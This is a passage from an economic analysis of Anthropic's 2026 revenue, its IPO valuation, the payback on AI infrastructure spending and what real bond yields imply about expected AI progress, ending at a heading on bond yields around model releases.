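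The choice of dates also matters, because customers take time to adopt a new model. Anthropic's run rate had passed $47 billion in May, as Willison notes. That is 3.6 times OpenAI's figure for August 2025. By the end of October it was $81 billion, or 6.2 times. This is close to the formula's prediction from Claude Fable 5, but only because revenue had four more months to grow, during which newer models raised the index again. If the index kept gaining 15 points a year, it was about 18 points above GPT-5 by the end of October, and the formula would have predicted about 16-fold growth.

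### What Anthropic's accounts added

Run rates come from announcements and leaks, so it helps to compare them with a company's accounts. Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic's *S-1* became public on October 26, 2026, with third-quarter revenue left blank. A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) supplied the results. Under SEC rules, the June accounts would have become too old to use on November 13 (National Law Review, *Anthropic's S-1*, 2026). Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion according to Oreskovic's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

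Sacra's company profile *Anthropic* gives the booked revenue for each quarter of 2026 from the filing. Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* (2026), a Turkish article that cites CNBC, adds the first quarter's growth rate. The run rates in the last column come from Willison, Axios and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026).

| Quarter of 2026 | Booked revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Booked revenue × 4 | Run rates from around that time |
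|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.73 billion | 132% | $18.9 billion | About $9 billion (end of 2025), over $30 billion (April 6) |
| Second | $11.56 billion | 144% | $46.2 billion | Over $47 billion (May) |
| Third | $16.96 billion | 47% | $67.8 billion | $65 billion (end of July), $71 billion (end of September) |

A quarter's booked revenue times four gives the average yearly pace for that quarter, so it should be close to the run rate in the middle of the quarter. For Anthropic, the two figures were close in both the second and third quarters, which is good evidence that its run rates weren't exaggerated.

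Annualized revenue figures respond quickly to changes in usage. According to a definition that Willison (2026) quotes from Reuters Breakingviews, Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of pay-per-use sales by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription revenue. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that most of the company's revenue comes from businesses that pay per use. These customers can cut their usage from one month to the next, so an annualized month of their spending is a less reliable guide to future revenue than signed year-long subscriptions.

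Comparing one company's booked revenue with another's run rate can be badly misleading. OpenAI reportedly booked $13.07 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, while Anthropic booked $4.59 billion. Comparing OpenAI's 2025 total with Anthropic's October run rate would make Anthropic look six times larger.

The accounts also allow a fairer test of the AI Futures Project's estimate, because the data came after the project published it. Growth of 5 to 7 times a year means about 50 to 63 percent in three months. At that rate, Anthropic's run rate would have risen from $65 billion at the end of July to between $97 billion and $106 billion by the end of October. The unadjusted formula would have given $116 billion. The actual run rate was $81 billion, which is 25 percent growth in three months, equivalent to 2.4 times a year.

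Three months is a short test, and growth was uneven. Anthropic's run rate rose only 9 percent in August and September combined, then 14 percent in October. At October's pace, it would grow nearly fivefold in a year, which is almost within the project's range.

There are two plausible explanations for the slow summer. The first, held by thezvi, is that customers moved to rivals. He expected Anthropic to recover in the fourth quarter because its new Claude Opus 5.5 was again the best model available, and October's growth fits his prediction. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the other possibility, that demand for Anthropic's products, including its coding tool Claude Code, is close to saturation. In that case growth should slow again once the boost from the new model fades, so one good month is not enough to rule it out.

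### Progress or diffusion

You and Bye ask whether revenue is growing because models are getting better or because more people are adopting existing ones. If better models are the main cause, revenue should keep growing for as long as models improve. Adoption usually slows after a few years, as a product reaches most of the people who want it.

The formula attributes all of the growth to progress, so it predicts that revenue would stop growing the day the index stopped rising. This is almost certainly wrong, because diffusion would continue. You and Bye estimate that if the two companies' combined run rate passed $300 billion within a year and progress then stopped, AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry.

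Past data can't easily separate the effects of capability and diffusion because the capability index has risen at a fairly steady pace. A formula based on index points therefore fits the history about as well as one based on years, which could just as easily describe diffusion. The two formulas would give different forecasts only if the index stalled or jumped.

Anthropic has both more large customers and more spending from existing ones. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that the number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the 12 months to September 30. Net revenue retention, which compares what the previous year's customers spend now with what they spent then, was about 900 percent, so those customers were spending roughly nine times as much. Total revenue rose about 13-fold over the 12 months, so if Anthropic measured both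 figures over the same period, older customers brought in about 70 percent of total revenue.

A company might spend nine times as much because Claude can now do work it couldn't do a year ago, or because the company has given more of its staff access to Claude. Revenue by model version would help separate these two causes, since growth in spending on an unchanged model would mostly come from diffusion.

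The distinction matters less if each advance in capability brings in a new group of uses that takes a few years to spread. Revenue would then keep following capability with a delay, and the formula would still be roughly right over long periods but wrong about the timing.

### Where the formula breaks down

Adoption of a product often follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens. When a run of successful products stacks several S-curves, the total can look like one smooth exponential. AI revenue may have this shape, according to You and Bye. OpenAI's GPT-3 earned at most tens of millions of dollars a year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then raised the company's annualized revenue to $1 billion in 2023, more than ten times as much, before growth slowed to about 3 times in 2024. Growth surged again after coding agents became good enough for regular use, around the release of Claude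 Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

The index averages many benchmarks, so it rises smoothly past thresholds like these, while customers may notice a sudden change. If so, the tenfold growth in revenue per 15 points is an average over a few sudden jumps and the slower periods between them. The next jump might come when AI can take on large projects or automate office work beyond coding. A forecaster who knew that the index would gain 15 points next year would still have to guess whether that gain would cross one of those thresholds.

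Even if thresholds kept arriving, the size of the economy would soon limit exponential revenue growth. If Anthropic's run rate grew tenfold each year, it would go from $81 billion to $81 trillion in three years. World output last year was $118 trillion, according to World Bank figures in Mint. By You and Bye's calculation, tripling every year would take frontier AI to the size of the world economy in about six years, though they don't consider that a reasonable forecast. Either growth slows well before then, or AI changes the economy so much that today's relationship between the index and revenue is unlikely to hold.

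Prices are another source of error, because revenue is the amount sold multiplied by the price. If customers used 20 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that models process) and the price per token fell by three quarters, revenue would grow fivefold. A price war could cut the price much further even if the models' capabilities stayed the same.

Revenue can rise while profit falls. Anthropic's revenue rose 47 percent in the third quarter, but the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, links the change to $5 billion the company spent on short-term computing.

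Revenue also depends on how a company divides its computing power between research and customers. A developer that raises the customers' share from 40 to 60 percent can sell 50 percent more without improving its models. It can't keep raising that share for long, and doing so leaves less computing power for the research that would raise the index later. The formula would miss the gain in revenue and then, when the index slowed, predict slower revenue growth from a higher starting point.

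The top developers have so far increased their computing power faster than the world has increased its total supply. Epoch AI expects this to become harder within a few years, when those developers may use a much larger share of the total. Growth in their computing power would then depend more directly on how fast the industry can produce chips and build data centers, and AI capex is already close to $1 trillion a year. A shortage would slow the index, which the formula can take into account, but it would also leave companies with less capacity to serve customers, which the formula leaves out.

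Some revenue is weak evidence of how useful AI is to the wider economy. Mint reports that Anthropic estimates 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including AI developers that trained their own models on Claude's answers. On revenue of $33 billion over nine months, that would be around $2 billion, and Anthropic could lose some of it by enforcing its rules more strictly.

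The larger statistical problem is that the formula covers only a few years, and two companies account for most of the revenue. Dozens of monthly run rates contain much less independent information than dozens of separate observations would, because growth came in two main bursts, after ChatGPT and after coding agents. Small errors in the index also matter. The project used 161 as the current value, which is 1.5 points below Claude Fable 5's score, and that difference changes predicted revenue by 26 percent.

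The evidence is thin, so a forecast needs a wide range. If Anthropic keeps growing at its pace since July, its $81 billion at the end of October 2026 would become about $195 billion a year later. The AI Futures Project's growth rates would give $405 billion to $567 billion, and the unadjusted formula would give $810 billion. I would put most weight between the first two estimates, because the only data that arrived after the project's forecast came in below it, but October's rebound suggests that the summer's slow growth may not last.

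## Working out what a valuation assumes

The forecasts of Anthropic's revenue for autumn 2027 run from about $195 billion to $810 billion, too wide a range to show whether its share price is reasonable. A forecaster can learn more by starting from the price, working out how much revenue would justify it, and then judging whether the company is likely to earn that much. Few buyers of AI shares seem to do this. In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, the finance professor Damodaran (2026) expected investors to price Anthropic and OpenAI on popular measures such as run rates instead of valuing their future cash flows.

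### From a price to a revenue target

Someone who buys a share wants its price to grow by at least the discount rate, r, every year. If the company pays no dividends and issues no new shares, its whole valuation has to grow at that rate, so after T years it must have multiplied by (1 + r)^T. By then investors will probably value the company as they value other established firms, at some multiple of its yearly profit. Profit is revenue times the profit margin, the share of revenue left after all costs and taxes. Putting these together gives

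valuation × (1 + r)^T = revenue in year T × profit margin × earnings multiple

Anthropic sold shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Suppose investors require a 15 percent annual return for five years, and that in 2031 Anthropic has a profit margin of 25 percent and a share price of 25 times earnings.

- The company must be worth 1.5 × 1.15⁵, or about $3.02 trillion, in autumn 2031.
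- At 25 times earnings, that takes a yearly profit of $121 billion.
- At a margin of 25 percent, that takes yearly revenue of $483 billion.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, was about $68 billion. Revenue would have to grow about sevenfold in five years, or 48 percent a year.

The multiple of 25 has some basis in current prices. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the average company in the Nasdaq 100, an index of large and mostly technology companies, traded at about 25 times the coming year's expected earnings and 34 times the past year's. At a multiple of 34, Anthropic would need only $355 billion and growth of 39 percent.

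The 48 percent covers only the first five years, and either multiple already includes a lot of growth after 2031. In the constant-growth formula, a price of 25 times next year's cash flow means that the required return, r, exceeds the growth rate, g, by 4 percentage points. Investors who require 10 percent from a mature company would be counting on 6 percent growth forever, even if the company could pay out all its profit.

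### The price kept moving

According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, prospective buyers thought in early October that Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. They lowered this to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances, and some talked of $1.1 trillion after the market fell on November 5. The final offer price was above the company's range of $70 to $78.

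The share price was just as unsettled. It closed at $97.17 on the first day of trading, November 19, and fell to $73.85 on November 25, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. On December 3 it closed at $121.04, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Up 45.8% in a Week* (2026). The table applies the same calculation to each price, using the roughly 18 billion shares that the $1.4 trillion target implies.

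| When | Share price | Valuation | Revenue needed in 2031 | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early October, buyers' highest estimate | | $2 trillion | $644 billion | 57% |
| November 10, top of the offer range | $78 | $1.4 trillion | $451 billion | 46% |
| November 18, final offer price | $83 | $1.5 trillion | $483 billion | 48% |
| November 25, lowest price | $73.85 | $1.3 trillion | $428 billion | 44% |
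| December 3, close | $121.04 | $2.2 trillion | $708 billion | 60% |

The shares rose 64 percent between the last two rows, and Anthropic published no quarterly results in those eight days. By the formula, the growth buyers needed rose from 44 percent to 60 percent. Nobody can forecast five years of growth precisely enough to choose between those numbers, which helps explain why the price of a young company can swing so widely.

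News reports gave the December valuation as $1.62 trillion, not $2.2 trillion, because they left out the options and restricted stock that the fully diluted count includes. Those will dilute existing owners' stakes when they become shares. HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever* puts the company at $1.5 trillion with those shares and $1.1 trillion without them, at the offer price. On the fully diluted count, Anthropic had probably passed October's $2 trillion estimate by December, although the $1.62 trillion figure might suggest it was still below it.

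Anthropic will presumably keep paying staff in shares and may sell more to raise money, which would dilute existing shareholders. If the number of shares grows by 3 percent a year, the company has to be worth 16 percent more after five years than it otherwise would to give each shareholder the same return. At the offer price, the revenue needed rises from $483 billion to $560 billion, and the required growth rises from 48 to 52 percent a year.

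### How much the assumptions matter

The next table holds the valuation at $1.5 trillion, the period at five years and the multiple at 25, and varies investors' required return and the profit margin.

| Required return | Margin of 15% | Margin of 25% | Margin of 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $644 billion (57% a year) | $387 billion (42%) | $276 billion (32%) |
| 15% | $805 billion (64%) | $483 billion (48%) | $345 billion (38%) |
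| 20% | $995 billion (71%) | $597 billion (54%) | $427 billion (44%) |

The highest figure is 3.6 times the lowest, but the growth rates differ less because small differences in growth compound into large differences in revenue over five years. In every cell, the offer price will look cheap to an investor who is sure Anthropic can grow 80 percent a year for five years and expensive to one who expects 20 percent. Most of the argument over the price is therefore about growth and margins, and the discount rate matters less.

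### Can Anthropic reach the margin?

Anthropic's losses are a poor guide to its future margin. Its net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), and about $94.3 billion of that was a paper charge on its convertible notes. Thezvi argues that investors should already treat those notes as shares. The operating loss, which leaves out such charges, was about $1.3 billion, or 4 percent of revenue.

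Serving customers is already very profitable. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that in the first half of the year Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to run its models for customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Marketing and fees to cloud partners reduced this to 66 cents. The company spent about 70 cents on everything else, mostly research, which produced the operating loss.

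If tax takes a quarter of profit, a 25 percent margin after tax requires about 33 percent before tax. Research spending would have to fall from 70 cents per dollar of revenue to 33. Anthropic could do this without cutting its research budget, because 33 percent of $483 billion is about $160 billion a year, seven times what it was spending in early 2026. But revenue would have to grow much faster than that budget while rivals spend heavily to overtake it. Anthropic also may not keep the 85 cents per dollar that remains after the cost of serving customers. Tom's Hardware points out that a shortage of computing power has held down that cost, and the company warns that its margins may fall as new hardware arrives before the revenue to pay for it.

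The computing contracts are the main threat to the margin. Of the $900.9 billion that Anthropic has committed, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, more than its annualized third-quarter revenue. About $452 billion is due by the end of 2030, so payments between September 2027 and then would average roughly $117 billion a year. National Law Review reports that Anthropic also expects to pay $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements with no fixed amount, which are not included in the $900.9 billion.

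Anthropic can pay these bills for a while. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that it had $132 billion in cash and similar investments at the end of June. Its share sales in November brought in about $105 billion more before fees. It can also leave some contracts early, including a SpaceX deal that it can cancel from 2027 with 90 days' notice.

If revenue follows the 48 percent path, it reaches about $220 billion in autumn 2029, and a bill of $117 billion takes about half of it. If revenue stays at October's $81 billion, the bill exceeds revenue. Because the contracts fix the size of the bill, a change in revenue causes a proportionally larger change in what the company has left after paying it.

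Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Valued Anthropic At $77 A Share* reports that Damodaran treats the leases as nearly $500 billion of debt. The reverse calculation already includes the lease payments as costs that lower the profit margin, so also adding $500 billion to the valuation would count them twice.

### Why the same price can look too high and too low

Growth of 48 percent a year for five years would be exceptional for a company with $68 billion in revenue, but it is far slower than the capability forecasts imply. At the AI Futures Project's growth rates of 5 to 7 times a year, Anthropic's run rate would go from $81 billion to the 2031 target of $483 billion in about a year, reaching it in autumn 2027. Even at 2.4 times a year, the disappointing pace of August to October, it would take about two years.

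Someone who believes the fast forecast should find $1.5 trillion cheap. If revenue reached $483 billion after one year and investors still paid 25 times earnings at a 25 percent margin, the company would be worth $3 trillion then and $2.6 trillion today. Using the same formula, someone who expects revenue to grow 20 percent a year gets $169 billion of revenue in 2031 and a value today of about $530 billion, roughly a fifth of the $2.6 trillion.

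The price also can't be converted directly into a forecast of AI progress. Under the project's unadjusted formula, a sixfold rise in revenue corresponds to about 12 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or nine months of progress at the current pace. Investors may expect much more progress than that in five years, but also expect Anthropic to lose customers, cut its prices or face tighter regulation.

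Reuters reported, in an article carried by Euronext, that an earlier version of the valuation depended on revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow about 75 percent a year from the third quarter of 2026 to reach that level. Growth could then slow to about 34 percent a year and revenue would still reach $483 billion in 2031. Investors who relied on this forecast expected much slower growth than the capability forecasters did, but they still needed several years of rapid growth.

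Analysts who work forward from cash flows disagree just as much. Mint's *Anthropic IPO mega valuation* breaks down Damodaran's main estimate of $1.475 trillion. He assumed revenue of $1 trillion in 2036, which requires growth of about 31 percent a year, an operating margin of 27.5 percent and a cost of capital (the average return that lenders and shareholders require) of 9.74 percent. He later raised his estimates of computing costs and the burden of regulation, which lowered his valuation to about $1.35 trillion, or $77 a share. He said it "terrifies" him to be so close to the bankers' price.

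The research firm New Constructs thinks Anthropic may be worth only $144 billion. *'Most ridiculous IPO of 2026'* (Dina, 2026) reports the firm's calculation that a $2 trillion valuation requires Anthropic to make twice Nvidia's profits by 2035. Nvidia made over $120 billion last year, so Anthropic would need about $240 billion in profit, or $960 billion of revenue at a 25 percent margin. Damodaran's main estimate has Anthropic earning almost the same amount in 2036. New Constructs considers absurd what Damodaran considers the most likely outcome, and the arithmetic can't show which of them is right.

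Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, argues that nobody can forecast the distant cash flows of a company that only recently began selling anything like its present product, so the inputs to a valuation matter far more than the mathematics. This is a strong objection to any single estimate of Anthropic's value, but it applies less to the reverse calculation, which only states what would have to happen for buyers to earn their return. A forecaster who can't predict what Anthropic will earn in 2031 can still judge whether $483 billion seems more or less likely than not.

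### What the whole build-out must earn

The same reasoning applies to the industry's spending on chips and data centers. The most detailed estimate comes from Goldman Sachs. *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026) puts AI capex at $765 billion in 2026, $1.6 trillion in 2031, and $7.6 trillion in total over the six years. It starts from Wall Street's forecasts of Nvidia's data center sales, assumes that Nvidia receives 75 percent of all spending on AI computing, and adds the buildings and power that the chips need. It does not estimate whether customers will pay for any of it, and it presents the figures as a baseline for testing assumptions, not as a forecast.

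How much revenue would repay it? An owner who spends an amount K on equipment that lasts n years, and wants a return of r, needs a yearly payment of

K × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

This is the formula for mortgage payments. Lee and Greenbaum assume that each chip, with its share of the server, costs $80,500 and uses 3 kilowatts, or 3.6 with cooling and other overheads. At their prices of $15 million per megawatt for the data center and $2,500 per kilowatt for new power, the building adds about $54,000 and the power supply $9,000. If the owner wants a return of 10 percent a year, and the chip lasts 5 years, the building 20 and the power plant 25, the yearly payments are about $21,200, $6,300 and $1,000. They total $28,500, about 20 percent of what the owner spent.

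By 2031 the chips bought in 2026 would be at the end of their lives, leaving about $6.8 trillion of newer equipment to repay. Paying off a fifth of that each year would take nearly $1.4 trillion, before electricity and staff. AI developers would have to pay most of it out of their own revenue. Anthropic spent 55 percent of its revenue on computing in the first half of 2026. If that were typical, the industry would need about $2.5 trillion of revenue a year, or about $3.4 trillion if computing took a healthier 40 percent.

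Published estimates are of a similar size. The consulting firm Bain calculated that AI companies would need about $2 trillion of yearly revenue by 2030 to pay for the computing power needed to meet demand, and expected them to fall $800 billion short, according to Quartz's *The AI boom will require $7 trillion in global investment, Brookfield says*. The Week's *The AI bubble* gives a figure of $3.5 trillion by 2032, about 9 percent of US output, and says the companies are unlikely to earn it. It names no source for that figure, but it cites a Brookings Institution paper that projects $10 trillion of AI spending between 2025 and 2032.

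For comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of $105 billion in August 2026. That would have to slightly more than double every year to reach $2 trillion in 2030, or grow about 80 percent a year to reach $3.5 trillion in 2032. These growth rates overstate the difficulty, because other companies also earn money from AI. Google and Meta, for example, use some of their chips to choose which advertisements people see, and the benefit appears in their advertising revenue.

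These estimates depend heavily on how long chips last, which Lee and Greenbaum call the most influential assumption in their model. If a chip lasts six years instead of four, the yearly payment in the example above falls by about a fifth. Nvidia releases a better design every year, which pushes owners to replace chips sooner. But in spring 2026, rental prices for older models such as the A100 and H100 were high enough to suggest useful lives of five or six years or more. Lee and Greenbaum say those prices may only reflect the current shortage, in which case chips would lose value quickly once supply caught up.

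The build-out also requires faster growth than Anthropic's share price does. If the industry earned $2.5 trillion in 2031 and Anthropic earned $483 billion, Anthropic would have about a fifth of the total, but in August 2026 it had more than three fifths of the combined run rate of the two largest developers. Investors who paid $83 may expect competitors to take much of the market. They may also expect companies to build less than the baseline, which is possible because most of the spending is years away and not all of it is committed.

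### Who keeps the profit

AI can be worth trillions to its users without making trillions for the companies that sell it. Quartz reports that Brookfield, an investment company with large data center holdings and therefore an interest in a high figure, expects $7 trillion of AI investment to produce $10 trillion a year in productivity gains. Even if Brookfield is right, AI companies would have to collect between a quarter and about a third of those gains to reach $2.5 trillion to $3.5 trillion in annual revenue. They could do that only if customers couldn't get the same thing for less elsewhere.

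So far, the makers of scarce hardware have profited most. Nvidia's gross margin on data center chips, the share of sales left after the cost of making the chips, is about 75 percent. OpenAI, by contrast, had an adjusted operating loss of about $10.9 billion on third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion, according to an opinion column in Fakti. A developer that rents computing power indirectly pays Nvidia's margin, so it has a strong reason to use other chips.

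Lee and Greenbaum explain that when computing gets cheaper, buyers can either use more of it or spend less. If they use more, total spending stays about the same and the profit moves from Nvidia to cloud companies and users. If they have a fixed amount of work to do, spending falls. Lee and Greenbaum think the current boom is closer to the first case.

Competition also pushes down the price of the models themselves. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a typical task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and greater efficiency, and that it preserved its margins. OpenAI has told investors that it cut prices on its cheaper models, that usage rose and that more cuts were possible. If prices fell 40 percent every year, usage would have to grow about 2.5-fold a year for revenue to grow 48 percent a year, or roughly 90-fold over five years.

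The most direct threat is from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without paying the developer. Suppose they trail the best closed models by about four months. At 15 points a year on the Epoch index, that is a gap of 5 points, which means their time horizon is roughly half as long. A customer who wants an agent to finish a day's programming would pay a good deal for the better model, but one who wants to summarize emails would not. Each year the free models can do more kinds of work, so developers can keep charging high prices only if customers keep finding new work that needs the latest model.

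Damodaran's estimate of Anthropic's margin rests on this division. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, he expects operating margins of about 10 percent in the mass market, where cheap and often open models compete, and about 40 percent in the premium market. He assumes that Anthropic gets 75 percent of its revenue from the premium market, which gives a margin of 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 10 = 32.5 percent before he allows for regulation. If only 25 percent came from the premium market, the margin would be 17.5 percent. At a 25 percent tax rate, the revenue needed to justify the offer price would then rise from $495 billion to about $920 billion, even if capability improved just as fast.

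Anthropic also depends on companies that compete with it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell it computing power and resell Claude, and Amazon and Google are also investors (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*). These companies can profit from AI whether or not Anthropic does. Five customers provide about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, though companies that build Claude into their daily work may find it costly to switch. Damodaran notes that nobody has yet tested whether they will stay.

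### Uncertainty can raise a fair price

All of these calculations use one growth rate, as if investors knew it. The economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi argue that not knowing the growth rate raises the fair price of a young company. Because growth compounds, growing faster than expected adds more to a company's value than growing slower by the same amount takes away.

With the same 15 percent return, 25 percent margin and multiple of 25, Anthropic would be worth $1.5 trillion if investors were certain of 48 percent growth. If they instead thought growth was equally likely to be 20 percent or 76 percent, the average would still be 48 percent, but the values would be very different.

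| Growth each year | Revenue in 2031 | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $169 billion | $0.53 trillion |
| 48% | $483 billion | $1.50 trillion |
| 76% | $1,148 billion | $3.57 trillion |

The fair price under uncertainty is the average of $0.53 trillion and $3.57 trillion, or about $2.05 trillion, which is 37 percent higher than it would be without uncertainty. The reverse calculation therefore overstates the growth investors need to expect. With the same spread of 28 points either way, a price of $1.5 trillion is fair if growth is equally likely to be 10 percent or 66 percent, an average of only 38 percent.

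Limited liability adds to the effect, because shareholders can't lose more than they paid. Mint reports that in Damodaran's worst case, with revenue of only $200 billion in 2036 and high computing costs, Anthropic's equity is worth minus $373 billion. Shareholders would lose everything, and lenders and suppliers would bear the rest. In his best case, the equity is worth $4.04 trillion. If those were the only two possibilities, $1.5 trillion would be a fair price if the best case had a 37 percent chance, and buyers at that price would probably lose all their money.

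Investors may demand a higher return for uncertainty, but how much higher depends on the kind of uncertainty. They can spread their money across many companies, so a risk that affects only one of them need not raise the required return much. In the example, the required return would have to rise from 15 to about 22 percent to cancel the gain.

Pástor and Veronesi (2009) use this distinction to explain why shares in new technologies often rise and then collapse. While a technology is used on a small scale, investors can avoid most of its risk by diversifying, and uncertainty supports high prices. If it spreads through the economy, its success or failure affects everybody's income, so diversifying no longer removes the risk. Investors then demand a higher return, and prices fall even though the technology is succeeding. Wang and Chen cite this work to explain why the shares of innovative companies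 can look like a bubble while investors are still learning what the companies are worth.

A crash can also occur without any change in the discount rate. In the two-scenario example, if investors pay $2.05 trillion and then learn that growth will be 20 percent, their shares lose 74 percent of their value. The old price was fair given what they knew, even if it looks foolish in hindsight. But this argument doesn't show that any actual AI share is fairly priced, because an investor can defend almost any price by assuming a wide enough range of outcomes. Anyone who uses it should have to say how likely the very good outcome is and how much Anthropic would earn in it.

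## What spending, bond yields and share prices say about expected AI progress

Buyers of AI shares rarely state the probabilities they have in mind, so a forecaster has to infer them from how people invest. AI companies' share prices are hard to interpret because they also depend on competition and profit margins. Holders of US government bonds don't have to worry about either, because the Treasury owes them the same amount whichever AI company wins. Companies' spending on data centers also gives some evidence of their expectations, because they lose money if demand for AI disappoints.

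A forecaster needs an economic model to infer beliefs about AI from any of these decisions, and the choice of economic model can reverse the conclusion. Standard theory predicts that better prospects for AI raise bond yields, but economists found that yields fell around the release of new AI models.

### Interest rates and fast growth

A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer earns by holding it until the borrower repays it, and the real yield is that return after inflation. The US Treasury sells inflation-protected bonds (TIPS), whose payments rise with consumer prices, so anyone can look up the real return that lenders accept over the next 30 years.

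Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in an essay first posted in January 2023 that this return would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon, whether they thought it would go well or badly. People who expect to be much richer have little reason to save, and people who expect humanity to die out have none. Either way there are fewer lenders, and borrowers have to offer higher rates. In symbols,

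r = ρ + δ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly probability of extinction and g is the yearly growth of consumption. The parameter σ measures how much people dislike having plenty at one time and little at another, which in this model is the same as risk aversion. Chow and colleagues include extinction risk in ρ, but separating the two makes each one's effect easier to see.

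Suppose that impatience is 1 percent, σ is 1 and there is no extinction risk. If consumption grows 2 percent a year, the real rate is 1 + 2 = 3 percent. If AI raises growth to 30 percent, a common threshold for "explosive" growth, the rate is 31 percent. Extinction risk of 1 percent a year adds about one percentage point, because lenders want compensation for the 1 percent chance that they won't be alive to be repaid.

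Actual rates were far below those levels. The 30-year real yield in the US was below zero in March 2022 and ended that year at 1.6 percent. Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond in 2021 at a yield of minus 2.4 percent. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or the bond market was badly wrong. Someone who believed the market was wrong could borrow cheaply or bet on rising rates, and Chow and colleagues estimated that such bets on US Treasury bonds alone could earn $1 trillion.

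The yield has risen since. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) put it at 2.7 percent around May 2026, before the autumn sell-off in AI shares.

### How much a low yield rules out

The 31 percent example assumes that everyone is certain about growth, and uncertainty greatly weakens the effect. For example, a bond pays $1 after inflation in 30 years, and there are only two possible futures. Consumption grows either 2 percent a year throughout, or 2 percent a year for 20 years and then 30 percent a year for the last 10. With the same impatience and σ as before, the bond is worth 41 cents today if people are certain of the ordinary future. It is worth 2.5 cents if they are certain of the explosive one, because an extra dollar means little to people who have become about 30 times richer.

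Buyers who are unsure pay the average of the two prices, weighted by probability. At even odds, that is about 21.6 cents, a yield of 5.1 percent.

| Chance of explosive growth after 20 years | Real yield on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 75% | 7.1% |
| 100% | 12.3% |

The yield rises slowly at first because nearly all of the bond's value comes from the ordinary future. Replacing explosive growth with extinction hardly changes the table, since a bond is worth nothing after extinction. A low yield is therefore strong evidence that investors aren't confident of either outcome within 30 years, but it is consistent with either a 10 percent chance or none.

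If AI were the only cause of the yield's rise from 1.6 to 2.7 percent, and investors had ruled out explosive growth at the end of 2022, the rise would correspond to a roughly 30 percent chance of explosive growth. But the yield also rose by more than 1.6 points between March and December 2022, a period that ended only a month after ChatGPT came out. Central bank policy, government borrowing and an aging population also affect real yields, and nobody knows exactly what the yield would be without AI.

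Historical data give the theory some support. Chow and colleagues found that higher real yields on inflation-linked bonds tended to come before faster growth over the following decades in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Their data overlap heavily and cover few countries, and earlier studies that used short-term rates found a weak or even negative relationship. For extinction risk, they had to rely on evidence about how individuals respond to changes in life expectancy. In Malawi, people saved more and invested more in education after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

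### Replies to the interest-rate argument

One objection is that AI may enrich only a few people, so everyone else would keep saving. Chow and colleagues answer that investors influence interest rates roughly in proportion to their wealth, so the newly rich would have the most influence. They also doubt that an economy could grow 30 percent a year without benefiting nearly everyone. Their answer is weaker if growth is slower, because most savers could easily miss out on the gains.

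Uncertainty is a more serious problem, because people who fear a bad outcome save more, which lowers interest rates. In Wachter and Wachter's model, AI eventually makes the economy grow by about 7 percent a year on average, but nobody knows when the jumps in productivity will come. Once AI dominates the economy, the safe interest rate rises by about two percentage points if risk aversion is 1, half a point if it is 3, and less than a tenth of a point if it is 6. Economists disagree about which value is right, so the same beliefs about AI could raise bond yields noticeably or barely.

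Faster growth would also make government debt safer. Wachter and Wachter calculate that two extra percentage points of growth a year for 30 years would reduce US debt from about 120 percent of yearly output to about 65 percent. Lenders would then demand less compensation for the risk of default, which could offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of any rise in yields. Other economists point out that people may keep saving if they expect AI to create new goods worth buying, or if they don't look far ahead.

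The claim that mispricing would attract traders also has a weakness, because someone who bets on higher rates earns nothing until other investors change their minds and may lose money for many years while waiting. A patient investor could still profit, so the wait explains a modest mispricing better than a huge one.

### Bond yields around model releases

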